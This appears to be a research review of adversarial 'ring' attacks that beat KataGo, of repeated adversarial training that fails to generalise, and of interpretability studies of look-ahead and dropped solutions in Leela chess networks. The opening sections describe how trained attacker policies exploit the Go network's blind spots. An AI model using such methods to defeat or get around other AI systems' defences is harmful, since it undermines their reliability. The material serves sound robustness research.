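In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more positions that KataGo misjudged. Within two months, the policy and value predictions had changed greatly in many of these positions.

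By May 2023 the training had largely stopped the original attacker from winning. *Early adversarial training*, another page by the researchers, reports that a KataGo network from that month, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the attacker.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, using about half the computation of its first training. The attacker began to win again, still by capturing rings, but now near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new training also lowered its win rate against the old KataGo network at 4,096 visits from 97.3% to 55.8%. Tseng and colleagues repeated the process against later networks.

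| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The rows for different networks don't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse, because the attackers also differed.

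Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the result. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker, trained after KataGo's final round, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate networks won 81% at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

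All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, and the differences between the rings look minor to a human. They varied in the size of the inner group or in where they were on the board. KataGo learned to handle the variants it had practised without learning a rule that covered the next one. In the Go Magic interview, Wu similarly says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that there are too many variants for the examples to cover. He considers the underlying problem unsolved.

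On 29 July 2026, the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformer networks and announced that its main training run would switch to them (KataGo, 2026). These networks are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. Earlier KataGo networks of different designs all trained on the same self-play games, so the transformers have probably trained on ring positions too. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an attacker against them. The results from Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness.

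### The network can fail one ply before the capture

One intuitive explanation for KataGo's lost rings is that it fails to look far enough ahead. On this view, the attackers delay the collapse until it's too many moves away for a single forward pass to detect. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the later attacks, first blamed convolutions, then suggested something like this after the transformer result.

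The one-stone changes are strong evidence that the distance to the capture doesn't explain the raw network's error. They break the ring but leave the liberties and the best moves the same, so the capture is just as far away, yet the evaluation changes dramatically.

The attacker's early games also support this. Wang and colleagues had a Go expert examine games from throughout the attacker's training. About halfway through, the attacker was already using rings to beat KataGo playing without search, and its traps were often shorter than three plies. In the shortest traps, the attacker captured the ring immediately after KataGo's losing move.

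KataGo's network misjudges rings even when the capture is one ply away. If we grouped its mistakes by the number of plies before the capture, the rings lost in later games would look like failures to read six or eight plies ahead. To measure how far the network reads in a long fight, a test would need to compare fights of different lengths between groups of the same shape.

Length may well be the problem in other Go positions too. Wang and colleagues constructed one in which Black has a row of separate groups and can win by following a simple rule, connecting two groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo plays both sides, Black still loses 40% of the time. They suspect this is because Black has to follow the rule many times without a mistake. The errors compound here as they do in long mates.

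### Why search helps so late

Search can correct a misread ring only if it reaches a position that the network judges correctly, and that position may come just before the capture or after it. Until then, every new position adds another wrong evaluation to the search's average.

The search is also unlikely to follow the line that leads to the capture. If the value head rates all the moves about equally, each move gets visits roughly in proportion to its policy probability. Suppose the policy head gives 1% to each move the attacker needs, because filling the liberties of a safe group seems pointless. In a three-ply trap, the attacker plays two moves after KataGo's mistake, so about one visit in 10,000 reaches the capture. In a five-ply trap it's one in a million, and in a nine-ply trap one in 10 billion. The 1% is only an assumption, but it shows how two more plies can put a capture out of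 reach of a very large search. Once the search finds the capture, it gives the attacker's line more visits and can start to look for a defence.

Wang and colleagues tested this on positions from games KataGo lost, at the point where it had its last chance to save the ring. KataGo had used 1,600 visits per move in those games. The table shows the number of positions in which it chose a correct move when given more search.

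| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected positions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Six positions with three-ply traps | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

KataGo still failed to solve the last of the three-ply traps at 1 million visits, but solved it at 2.5 million. An ordinary three-ply capture would need far less search. These traps need so much because both the policy head and the value head steer the search away from the danger.

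The attacker learned to set longer traps when KataGo searched more. In 25 games KataGo lost with the smaller search, the capture came an average of 6.4 plies after its last chance to prevent it. In 25 games it lost with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 plies, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find a saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five.

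## When a network misses a long line, had it found the move internally?

KataGo can misjudge a ring of stones one ply before losing it, so a miss on a long line doesn't necessarily mean that the line was too long. A chess network might also find the winning move in its middle layers and then switch to another move in its last ones. Puzzle scores can't show whether this happened, because the output is wrong either way. Researchers have therefore examined Leela's internal computations.

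### Look-ahead in solved puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with puzzles that Leela solves, because a network that fails a puzzle may never have represented the right line. Leela solved about 22,500 of the puzzles that their much weaker network missed, and they ran three tests on these.

The first method, activation patching, is the one Du used on Leela Zero's ladders. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example with one piece added or removed, so that Leela no longer favoured the original winning move. Leela keeps separate values for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so they could replace the values for one square in one layer at a time with those from the altered copy and measure how much less likely the right move became.

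In the puzzle where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and mates with a rook on h4 two plies later, the altered square was h6. Replacing h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, replacing h4 in the middle layers, and replacing g6 in the late layers. The order was the same across the whole set. In layer 10, replacing the destination of the third ply reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the most influential unrelated square reduced them by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

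The second test concerned how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through attention heads, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In head L12H12, one of these weights controls how much information flows from the third ply's destination square to the first ply's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

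For the third test, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. The probe predicted the solver's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, although the network's only input was the starting position.

All three tests concern the third ply, which is the solver's second move. They are good evidence that Leela uses information about the end of some mates in two when it chooses the first move, but they don't show that it does so in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

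### Following the line to the seventh ply

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines in the same network. The paper describes information about positions "up to seven moves ahead", where each move is a ply, or one player's turn. The seventh ply is the solver's fourth move, which gives checkmate in a mate-in-four puzzle.

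The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In one group of seven-ply puzzles, a probe was less accurate for each later move. Its accuracy for the seventh ply was low, though still above that of a probe on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the network's limit. Only about 2,200 puzzles were long enough for this part of the study.

The effect of patching the destination of a later solver move also varied between puzzles of the same length, depending on how the moves interacted. It was strong if the opponent had just captured the piece the solver moved before, moderate if the opponent's reply went to an unrelated square, and weak if the solver's later move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This pattern looked similar at the third, fifth and seventh plies, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism along the line instead of having a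 separate one for each distance.

Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about 50%. Patching the solver's second move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if the network compares the consequences of both moves, though Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

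### Solutions that appear midway and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues studied the puzzles Leela misses, using the same network as Jenner and Cruz, which is older and smaller than BT4. They found a way to see which move the network prefers after each of its 15 layers. To read out layer 8, for example, they zeroed everything the later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the numbers, and passed the result to the normal policy head.

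They call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move has the highest probability after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To build a large set, they applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues, which exclude mates in one and require the weaker network to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply one above 70%. They also required Leela to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to ensure it could find the rest of the line.

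This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Leela solved another 23,601 that passed the same filters. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Sandmann and colleagues saw solutions disappear in the same way in four other Leela networks, but all were narrower than BT4 or no wider than the main network they studied.

### Did the middle layers find the move or stumble on it?

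An intermediate layer can rank a move first without any calculation. Early layers tend to rank captures highly, and later ones often rank checks highly. In the set of 8,648, 77.9% of the right moves are captures and 76.9% are checks, so a layer that simply favored captures or checks would sometimes rank the right move first by luck.

The ranking also changes a lot in puzzles that Leela solves. In one mate in two, the winning knight move first takes the lead after layer 6, with 26.7% (the layers are numbered 0 to 14). A losing queen check overtakes it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads in layer 12 with 51.7%, but the knight move finishes at 87.5%. If the rook move had finished first, the puzzle would have counted as forgotten, but the knight move's early lead would have been weak evidence that the network had found the mate.

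Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. The results resembled those for solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching the third ply's destination | Larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares in 85.9% of puzzles |
| Setting the one weight in L12H12 to zero | Reduces the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
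| Probe for the third ply | Up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles |

Part of the gap in probe accuracy may come from the puzzles themselves, since a probe on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

These tests show that information about the solver's second move is present and affects the output, but not that it caused the right move to rank first in the first place. To test this more directly, Sandmann and colleagues used the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the look-ahead connection in L12H12 and a similar one in another head, the right move lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they instead cut the strongest unrelated connection in each head.

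So at least some forgotten solutions depend on look-ahead. The true share could be well above 32%, because the same information can travel by other routes. But the test covers only 44% of the forgotten puzzles, because in the rest the right move was no longer the network's top choice by that stage. It also involves only the solver's second move, so we can't tell from it whether the network had also represented the third and fourth moves of a forgotten mate in four.

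### A late shift towards safe moves

In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, where Leela drops the right move, its final choice is a quiet move. The right moves it drops are often sacrifices. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, without the special filters, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

To measure this shift, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation terms in an old version of Stockfish. These score features of a position such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated how much a feature would change on average if the network drew its move from that layer's probabilities:

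$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

Here *c*(*s*) is the feature's score in the current position *s*, *s*ₘ is the position after move *m*, and *π*_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer *ℓ* gives to *m*. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

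In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the attention part of the last layer. It drops from first place only in the final step, which processes each square separately.

To test whether the shift causes the misses, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers while it ran. They used ordinary game positions to calculate which direction of change makes Leela give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then moved the numbers after layer 13 in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and its score on the general set rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Changes in random directions helped far less.

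This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the misses, but weaker evidence that the network had already worked out the solutions. With the same change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks much more often than normal games do, so making the network more aggressive should help on many puzzles whether or not it had calculated anything. The change made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

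The preference for safety probably helps the network in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail. Removing the last layer would make Leela a much weaker player. But the training objective does not reward dropping the right moves in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Such positions are probably too rare in self-play for training to have corrected the general preference.

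### A mate in one that came second

In the mate in one that BT4 misses, for example, the network prefers a pawn capture on g7 to the mating queen capture on h7. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes the pawn capture as the more conservative choice.

The researchers approximated BT4's layers with many small components, most of which are inactive in any given position, so they could change one at a time and observe the effect on the move. Three components carry information from White's bishop on d3 to h7, where the queen, protected by the bishop, gives mate. Blocking that flow lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention lowered it to 0.7%.

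Another component marks the squares that Black's rook defends, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, as if the rook were guarding the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. BT4 had therefore represented both that the bishop supports the queen and that the rook can't recapture.

White's own pawn on g2 kept BT4 from choosing the mate. Removing that pawn makes BT4 choose it, but also changes the position. The researchers got almost the same result without changing the board by switching off the component that detects the pawn, which raised BT4's probability for the mate to 90.6%. They trace the problem to BT4 giving too much weight to defensive features around its own king.

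This is only one position, and a mate in one needs no look-ahead beyond the move itself. But BT4 is the network whose accuracy has been measured at each mate length, and here it represented the main facts behind the mate internally but ranked another move higher.

### The right move is usually a close second

Miłosz and colleagues found that BT4 ranked the right move second in 71% of the 6,840 positions where it chose a wrong one, and sixth or lower in only 186.

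| Probability BT4 gave to the right move | Positions | Share of BT4's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 6% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | 20% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 42% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | 32% |

BT4 rarely overlooks the right move completely. In about three quarters of its errors, it gives the move at least 15%.

Miłosz and colleagues connect this to the late override that Sandmann and colleagues found. The connection is plausible, but these figures come only from BT4's final output. A move can come second because earlier layers computed that it wins and later layers lowered its ranking, or because the network ranks it highly as a check or capture without having computed why it works. Many tactical positions have only a few serious candidates, so a move can come second without much calculation. To separate these explanations, someone would have to read out BT4's middle layers at the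 same 6,840 positions.

### What the value head shows before and after the move

Two findings about the value head seem at first to conflict. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Miłosz and colleagues found that at many of BT4's errors, the value head's evaluation barely reflects the win.

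The two results come from different inputs. In the 97.0% comparison, the researchers played each move on the board and ran the network again on the new position, so the network no longer had to find the first move and the remaining line was one ply shorter. Miłosz and colleagues instead ran the value head on the position where BT4 still had to choose a move.

Sandmann and colleagues also made the second kind of measurement, and it agrees with the BT4 result:

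| Average chance of winning, according to the value head | Before the right move | After the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win before the move. For BT4, Miłosz and colleagues report the network's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. The median was 0.02, or nearly even, at the errors that their later fine-tuning corrected, and 0.18, a small advantage, at the others.

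BT4's value head also tends to rate the position after the winning move higher than the position after BT4's choice. In five of the six examples Miłosz and colleagues show, the gap is 17 to 50 percentage points. In one of these, a queen sacrifice leads to mate in three. The value head gives White an expected score of 100% after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives, yet the policy head ranks the sacrifice third. In the sixth example, a winning knight sacrifice gets only 3%, less than the moves that fail.

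The 97.0% figure therefore shows that Leela could recognise the win when given one extra ply, not that it had found the move in its original forward pass.

Does the low estimate before the move show the opposite, that Leela hadn't found the win? Sandmann and colleagues point out that it is roughly what the policy head's own probabilities imply. If you take the value of the position after each legal move and average them using those probabilities,

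$$\hat V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

the chance of winning comes to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. More than half of it comes from the right move, which gets a probability of 16.9% and wins about 76% of the time. The two heads are consistent, and both undervalue the winning move.

However, the value head learned from games in which Leela searched, and the training search puts the right move first in 99.4% of these puzzles, so a value head that had detected the win should predict one. Its low estimate is therefore some evidence that the network hadn't fully solved the position. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both heads use the output of the same last layer, and if that layer discards the solution, the value head can lose it too.

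### How much of the fall could forgotten moves explain?

No one appears to have published a count of forgotten puzzles by mate length, so their share of the misses at each length is unknown, but the results on the general puzzle set allow an estimate of their overall share.

Leela failed about 1,140 of those 10,000 puzzles. Let *F* be the number it had forgotten and *U* the number that no layer had solved. The push away from safety solved 62.4% of the first group and 34.4% of the second, 519 puzzles in total:

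$$F+U=1140,\qquad 0.624F+0.344U=519$$

About 450 puzzles, or 40% of the failures, count as forgotten, meaning that a single intermediate layer would have played the whole solution. Some layers will have done so by luck, especially in short puzzles, so Leela had probably calculated the answer in fewer than 40% of its misses.

The table shows how the accuracies that Miłosz and colleagues measured would change if the same 40% applied to BT4 at every mate length, and if BT4 stopped dropping these solutions and made no new mistakes.

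| | BT4's misses | 40% of the misses | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | 1.2% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| Mate in three | 7.4% | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| Mate in four | 22.8% | 9.1% | 86.3% |
| Mate in five | 42.0% | 16.8% | 74.8% |

BT4 would do much better on mates in five, but its accuracy would still fall by about 25 points from mates in one to mates in five. Forgotten moves could explain most of the fall only if they made up a much larger share of the misses on long mates.

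The limited evidence on length suggests that forgotten moves make up a smaller share of the misses as mates get longer. About half of the forgotten mates are mates in two, and the rest are longer. In the test set of Razlighi and colleagues, mates in two outnumber longer mates by 944 to 403. If the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues started from had a similar mix, a longer mate was a little more than twice as likely as a mate in two to end up in the forgotten set, but BT4 would miss longer mates about ten times as often as mates in two.

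That comparison is rough. It combines two networks, and the smaller one may miss many more mates in two than BT4 does. The filters are also more likely to exclude long mates, because Leela had to give more than 50% to every later solver move, and a longer line has more moves that can fail. A count using only BT4 and mates of known length, without that filter, could give a different result.

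## Do larger networks, more training or more computation reduce the fall?

Chess networks have improved with better training, larger sizes and better designs, but few of the results are grouped by solution length.

### Training BT4 on its own games, without search

BT4 originally learned to imitate the results of tree searches. Miłosz and colleagues then trained it further by having it play against itself without search. They ran 1,024 games at a time for 2,000 steps, about two million moves in total.

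At each step the network picks a move at random, with the more probable moves picked more often. The value head then judges whether the move turned out better than expected:

$$A = \bigl(1-v(s')\bigr)-v(s)$$

Here *v*(*s*) is the expected score for the side to move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, and *s*′ is the position after the move. The opponent is to move in *s*′, so the formula uses 1 − *v*(*s*′). Suppose the value head gives White an expected score of 0.6 before a White sacrifice and gives Black 0.1 after it. Then *A* is (1 − 0.1) − 0.6 = 0.3, and training makes the sacrifice more likely.

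Training can help with misses in which the value head rates the position as won only after the winning move has been played. It can use that evaluation to teach the policy head to favour the move in the position before it.

With nothing else in the objective, the network soon plays the same few moves every time. From the starting position, a single sequence of four plies ended up with 99.9% of the probability. The original BT4 spreads its play so widely that it takes about 22,000 different sequences to cover 95%. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Apart from a term for the value head and a correction for how the moves are sampled, each update minimises

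$$-A\log\pi(a)+\beta\sum_m \pi_0(m)\log\frac{\pi_0(m)}{\pi(m)}$$

where *a* is the move played, *π* is the policy in training, *π*₀ is BT4's original policy, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is large mainly when the new policy gives very little probability to a move that BT4 considered likely. Suppose BT4 gave two moves 50% each and the new policy gives them 99% and 1%. The penalty is then about 1.6, and it grows without limit as the second move's probability approaches zero. Miłosz and colleagues also tried the reverse penalty, which swaps the two policies in the formula. In this example the reverse penalty is only 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69, so the network can drop a move with little penalty.

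### Results on longer mates

The table compares the original BT4 with four versions trained on self-play. The solution probabilities are geometric means.

| | Accuracy, mate in four | Solution probability, mate in one | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.161 |
| No penalty | 79.2% | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.492 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
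| Bonus for spreading probability | 81.6% | 0.399 | 0.187 | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Reverse penalty | 81.3% | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.721 | 0.370 | 0.126 |
| Forward penalty | 81.4% | 0.954 | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.411 | 0.169 |

All four versions solve more mates in four than the original. Their accuracy on the shortest mates can hardly rise, so most of the gains are on mates in three or more. For the forward version, the fall in accuracy between mates in one and mates in four shrinks from about 23 percentage points to about 18.5.

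However, the training doesn't seem to help with longer lines in particular. The forward version removes about 18% of BT4's misses on mates in four and about 17% of its misses on the 100,000 puzzles of all kinds, where accuracy rises from 93.85% to 94.87%. Accuracy rises by more points on long mates mostly because BT4 was missing more of them.

The solution probabilities support this reading. The forward version raises them by 4% for mates in one, 9% for mates in two, 16% for mates in three and 19% for mates in four, but by only 5% for mates in five. Between mates in one and mates in five, the solution probability still falls by a factor of 5.6 with the forward version, compared with 5.7 for the original and 7.8 with the reverse penalty.

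### Training corrected only the near misses

Miłosz and colleagues then looked at the 6,840 positions where the original BT4 had chosen a wrong move. The forward version chose the right move in 1,595 of them, or 23%.

The forward and reverse versions were both much more likely to correct a position when BT4 had already given the right move a higher probability. Neither corrected any of the 390 positions where that probability was below 5%. They corrected about 4% of the positions between 5% and 15%, a little over a fifth of those between 15% and 30%, and about 41% of those above 30%. In the corrected positions, BT4 had typically given its wrong choice 6.5 percentage points more probability than the right move, compared with 24 points more in the positions that stayed wrong.

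Their explanation is that training can reinforce a good move only if the network sometimes plays it. A move with a probability of 2% is played about once in 50 visits to a position, and most positions in self-play occur only once. This is probably part of the reason, but the test puzzles come from human games and are unlikely to have appeared in self-play at all. The network must have improved on them by learning from other positions, and a modest change in its probabilities most easily changes its choice of move where two moves were already close.

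The same limit could explain why the gain in solution probability shrinks at mate in five. BT4 gives the winning first move less probability as mates get longer, so more of the misses on very long mates would be impossible to correct. Similarly, accuracy for the versions with a penalty improves by up to 3.5 points on puzzles rated 2400 to 2600, but by only 1.8 points on those rated above 2600.

It's also doubtful that the network now calculates the corrected lines in full, because the value head should then predict a win before the move. The policy head learned to play the correct moves in these positions, but the median difference between the value head's predicted chances of winning and losing rose only from 0.02 to between 0.08 and 0.10, which is still nearly even.

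### Training on puzzles alone

Training directly on puzzle solutions helps much more. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of BT4 for the same 2,000 steps on Lichess puzzles, after removing the test puzzles. It solved 96.8% of the 100,000 general puzzles, cutting BT4's misses by almost half. On puzzles rated 2400 or higher, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 68.0%, which cut misses by about a fifth.

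This copy has the same number of layers and computation per move as BT4. So a large share of BT4's misses on ordinary puzzles don't come from a limit on what a network of that size can do in one pass. Whether this also holds for long mates is unknown, because the mate results cover only the self-play versions.

But the copy became a much weaker player. Its rating without search fell by about 258 Elo points, and it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original BT4. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. Puzzles also always contain a strong move, so a network trained only on them may learn to play for a winning tactic in every position. That would raise its puzzle score but hurt its play in quiet positions. If so, some of the improvement comes from choosing attacking moves more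 often, not from better calculation.

Puzzle accuracy and playing strength also do not match closely among the self-play versions, though on a smaller scale. The version with the bonus for spreading probability had the highest puzzle accuracy of the four, at 94.9%, but its playing strength was indistinguishable from the original's. A version with a much larger bonus solved 83.1% of a 10,000-puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

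The forward version gained about 12 Elo points and the reverse version about 16, each with a margin of error of about 8. Both gains are small and each comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the two versions could easily change.

### Larger networks and better designs

Monroe and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and designs on the 10,000 puzzles from Ruoss and colleagues. In the table, "policy" means the network played its highest-ranked move, and "value" means it evaluated the result of every legal move. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed per move.

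| Network | Parameters | Move chosen by | Puzzles solved | Elo | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | Value | 86.2% | 2044 | 14 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | 136 million | Value | 92.7% | 2257 | 215 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | Value | 94.2% | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Policy | 82.1% | 2096 | 12.5 billion |
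| Leela, convolutional | 195 million | Value | 92.5% | 2168 | 249 billion |
| Leela, transformer | 191 million | Policy | 93.5% | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Leela, transformer | 191 million | Value | 97.2% | 2466 | 152 billion |

Larger networks clearly miss less often. Among the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, the miss rate falls from 13.8% at 9 million parameters to 7.3% at 136 million, and to 5.8% when the size is then doubled. That is about 15% fewer misses per doubling up to 136 million parameters and about 20% fewer for the last doubling, so there is no sign that the benefit was shrinking.

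A network's design matters at least as much as its size. The two Leela networks are almost the same size, but when they play from the policy head, the convolutional one misses 17.9% of puzzles and the transformer misses 6.5%. The transformer also needs fewer operations. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, because the convolutional network has 40 blocks and the transformer has only 15 layers.

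Any difference in training data between the two networks probably matters little. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that transformers reached almost identical strength whether the training games came from convolutional networks or from other transformers.

One advantage of the transformer is that any square can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The Leela transformer also adjusts these connections to the position. For example, the connections in one attention head follow the movements of many pieces early in the game but mainly the king's in the endgame.

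Monroe and colleagues tested this feature separately in networks of about four million parameters, all trained for the same number of steps. A network that learned only a fixed label for each square solved 61.0% of the puzzles. One that also used the distance and direction between squares solved 63.2%, and one with connections that adapt to the position solved 64.2%. The last two scores are too close to show with confidence which network solves puzzles better, but the adaptive network also played better.

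These small networks score far below the 191-million-parameter one, which solves 93.5%. The large network also has 15 layers instead of eight and trained for 6 million steps instead of 1.4 million, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

Each network has only one overall puzzle score, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger networks gain more on long lines than on short ones. A network could raise its overall score by 10 points just by learning to find more captures and mates in one. Testing this would require running networks of several sizes, with the same design and training, on the mate puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues used.

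### Strength after each layer

Another way to study depth is to read out moves from the intermediate layers of a single network. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between these layers in their Leela network, using each layer's highest-ranked move.

| Move read out after | Input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

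Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes for several layers, then rises sharply from layer 12. The last layer adds about 600 points.

Puzzle accuracy follows a similar pattern. The late improvement is strongest on highly rated puzzles, where accuracy rises up to 24.8 times as fast per layer in the last phase as in the middle one. This ratio makes the late improvement look larger than it is, because the middle layers add very little accuracy on these puzzles.

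Still, the gains begin at about the depth in this network where information about the solver's second move reaches the destination square of the first move, which fits the evidence of look-ahead there.

Only separately trained networks of different depths could show how much each extra layer adds. The late jump within a single network does not imply that a 16th layer would add another 600 points. The middle layers were never trained to produce a move, and until the last few layers their ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final one. Part of the jump probably comes from turning what the network has computed into a form that the policy head can use. A network with ten layers would have to do this by its tenth, and might show a similar jump there.

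### Running the network more than once

Even without a tree search, a program can use more computation on a move by running the network on the position after each legal move. With about 20 times the operations, the Leela transformer's miss rate falls from 6.5% to 2.8% and the convolutional network's from 17.9% to 7.5%, a reduction of almost 60% in both cases. Each run evaluates the position after the candidate move, so the remaining line is one ply shorter.

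This should move the fall to longer lines without removing it. After the first move of a mate in five, the value head still has to detect a win that is eight plies away. If it rates the position as equal, the extra runs do not help.

### What a few hundred rounds of search add

Tree search repeats this step many times and follows the most promising lines further. Sandmann and colleagues compared Leela with and without search on their solved and forgotten puzzles. They scored only the first move.

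The search that generates Leela's training data gets 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles right. It stops when further rounds barely change the result, which on these puzzles was typically after only about 860 rounds.

With its normal settings and a limit of 2,048 search rounds, Leela found the right move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles. Only 71 puzzles remained unsolved at every one of the six search limits tested, which ranged from 1 to 2,048 rounds.

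Search does so well here partly because the raw network nearly finds the right move. In the typical forgotten puzzle, the policy head gives that move a probability of about 16%, enough for the search to try it early. The value head then usually rates the resulting position as better for Leela than the one after its original choice. Self-play training corrected only about a fifth of BT4's errors when the right move had a probability between 15% and 30%. Training has to change weights that the network uses in every position, while a search can examine the position at hand.

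These puzzles are probably easier for search than Leela's other misses, because the set excludes every puzzle in which no intermediate layer preferred the right move and every puzzle in which Leela would have had trouble with a later move. The 99% figures therefore don't estimate how often search would find a mate in five that Leela misses without it.

Even a small search can replace some of the network's depth. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the engine with a policy read out just before the last layer. Without search, this policy found the right move in 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. It found 98.6% with eight rounds of search and 99.6% with 32.

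The moves that the search explores still depend on the policy head. In a composed problem described in *Chess AI* (2021), an earlier version of Leela failed to find a forced mate after searching 60 million positions. The policy head had given a probability of 15.8% to a capture on e3 and 7.4% to the check on f6 that starts the mate. The capture then received 92.5% of the search effort and the check 7.4%.

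When the researchers played the check for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. In the original search, it had examined about 4.4 million positions after the check, so it may have stopped close to the solution. If it had kept devoting the same share of its search to the check, it would have needed about 74 million positions in total to find the mate.

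## How many moves ahead do the curves say a network looks?

BT4 solves about three quarters of mates in four but fewer than 60% of mates in five. Whether figures like these mean that the network looks a set number of moves ahead, say four, depends on why it misses the longer mates. There are at least four possible explanations.

The network may have a fixed horizon, a number of moves beyond which it cannot follow a line. If so, its accuracy should be nearly perfect up to that length and drop straight to the guessing rate after it.

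The network may have a constant chance of error at each step. Every extra move would then reduce its accuracy by the same proportion, and accuracy would never reach zero at any length.

The network may recognise arrangements of pieces that tended to go with a certain move in training, rather than follow lines. Its accuracy would then depend on how common the arrangement was. Length would matter only indirectly, because long combinations come in more varieties and each variety is rarer.

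Or the network may find the winning move but rank another move above it. If so, it should miss winning moves in lines of every length, even mates in one, and the right move should usually rank close behind the one it plays.

More than one of these can be true of the same network, but it's easiest to test them separately.

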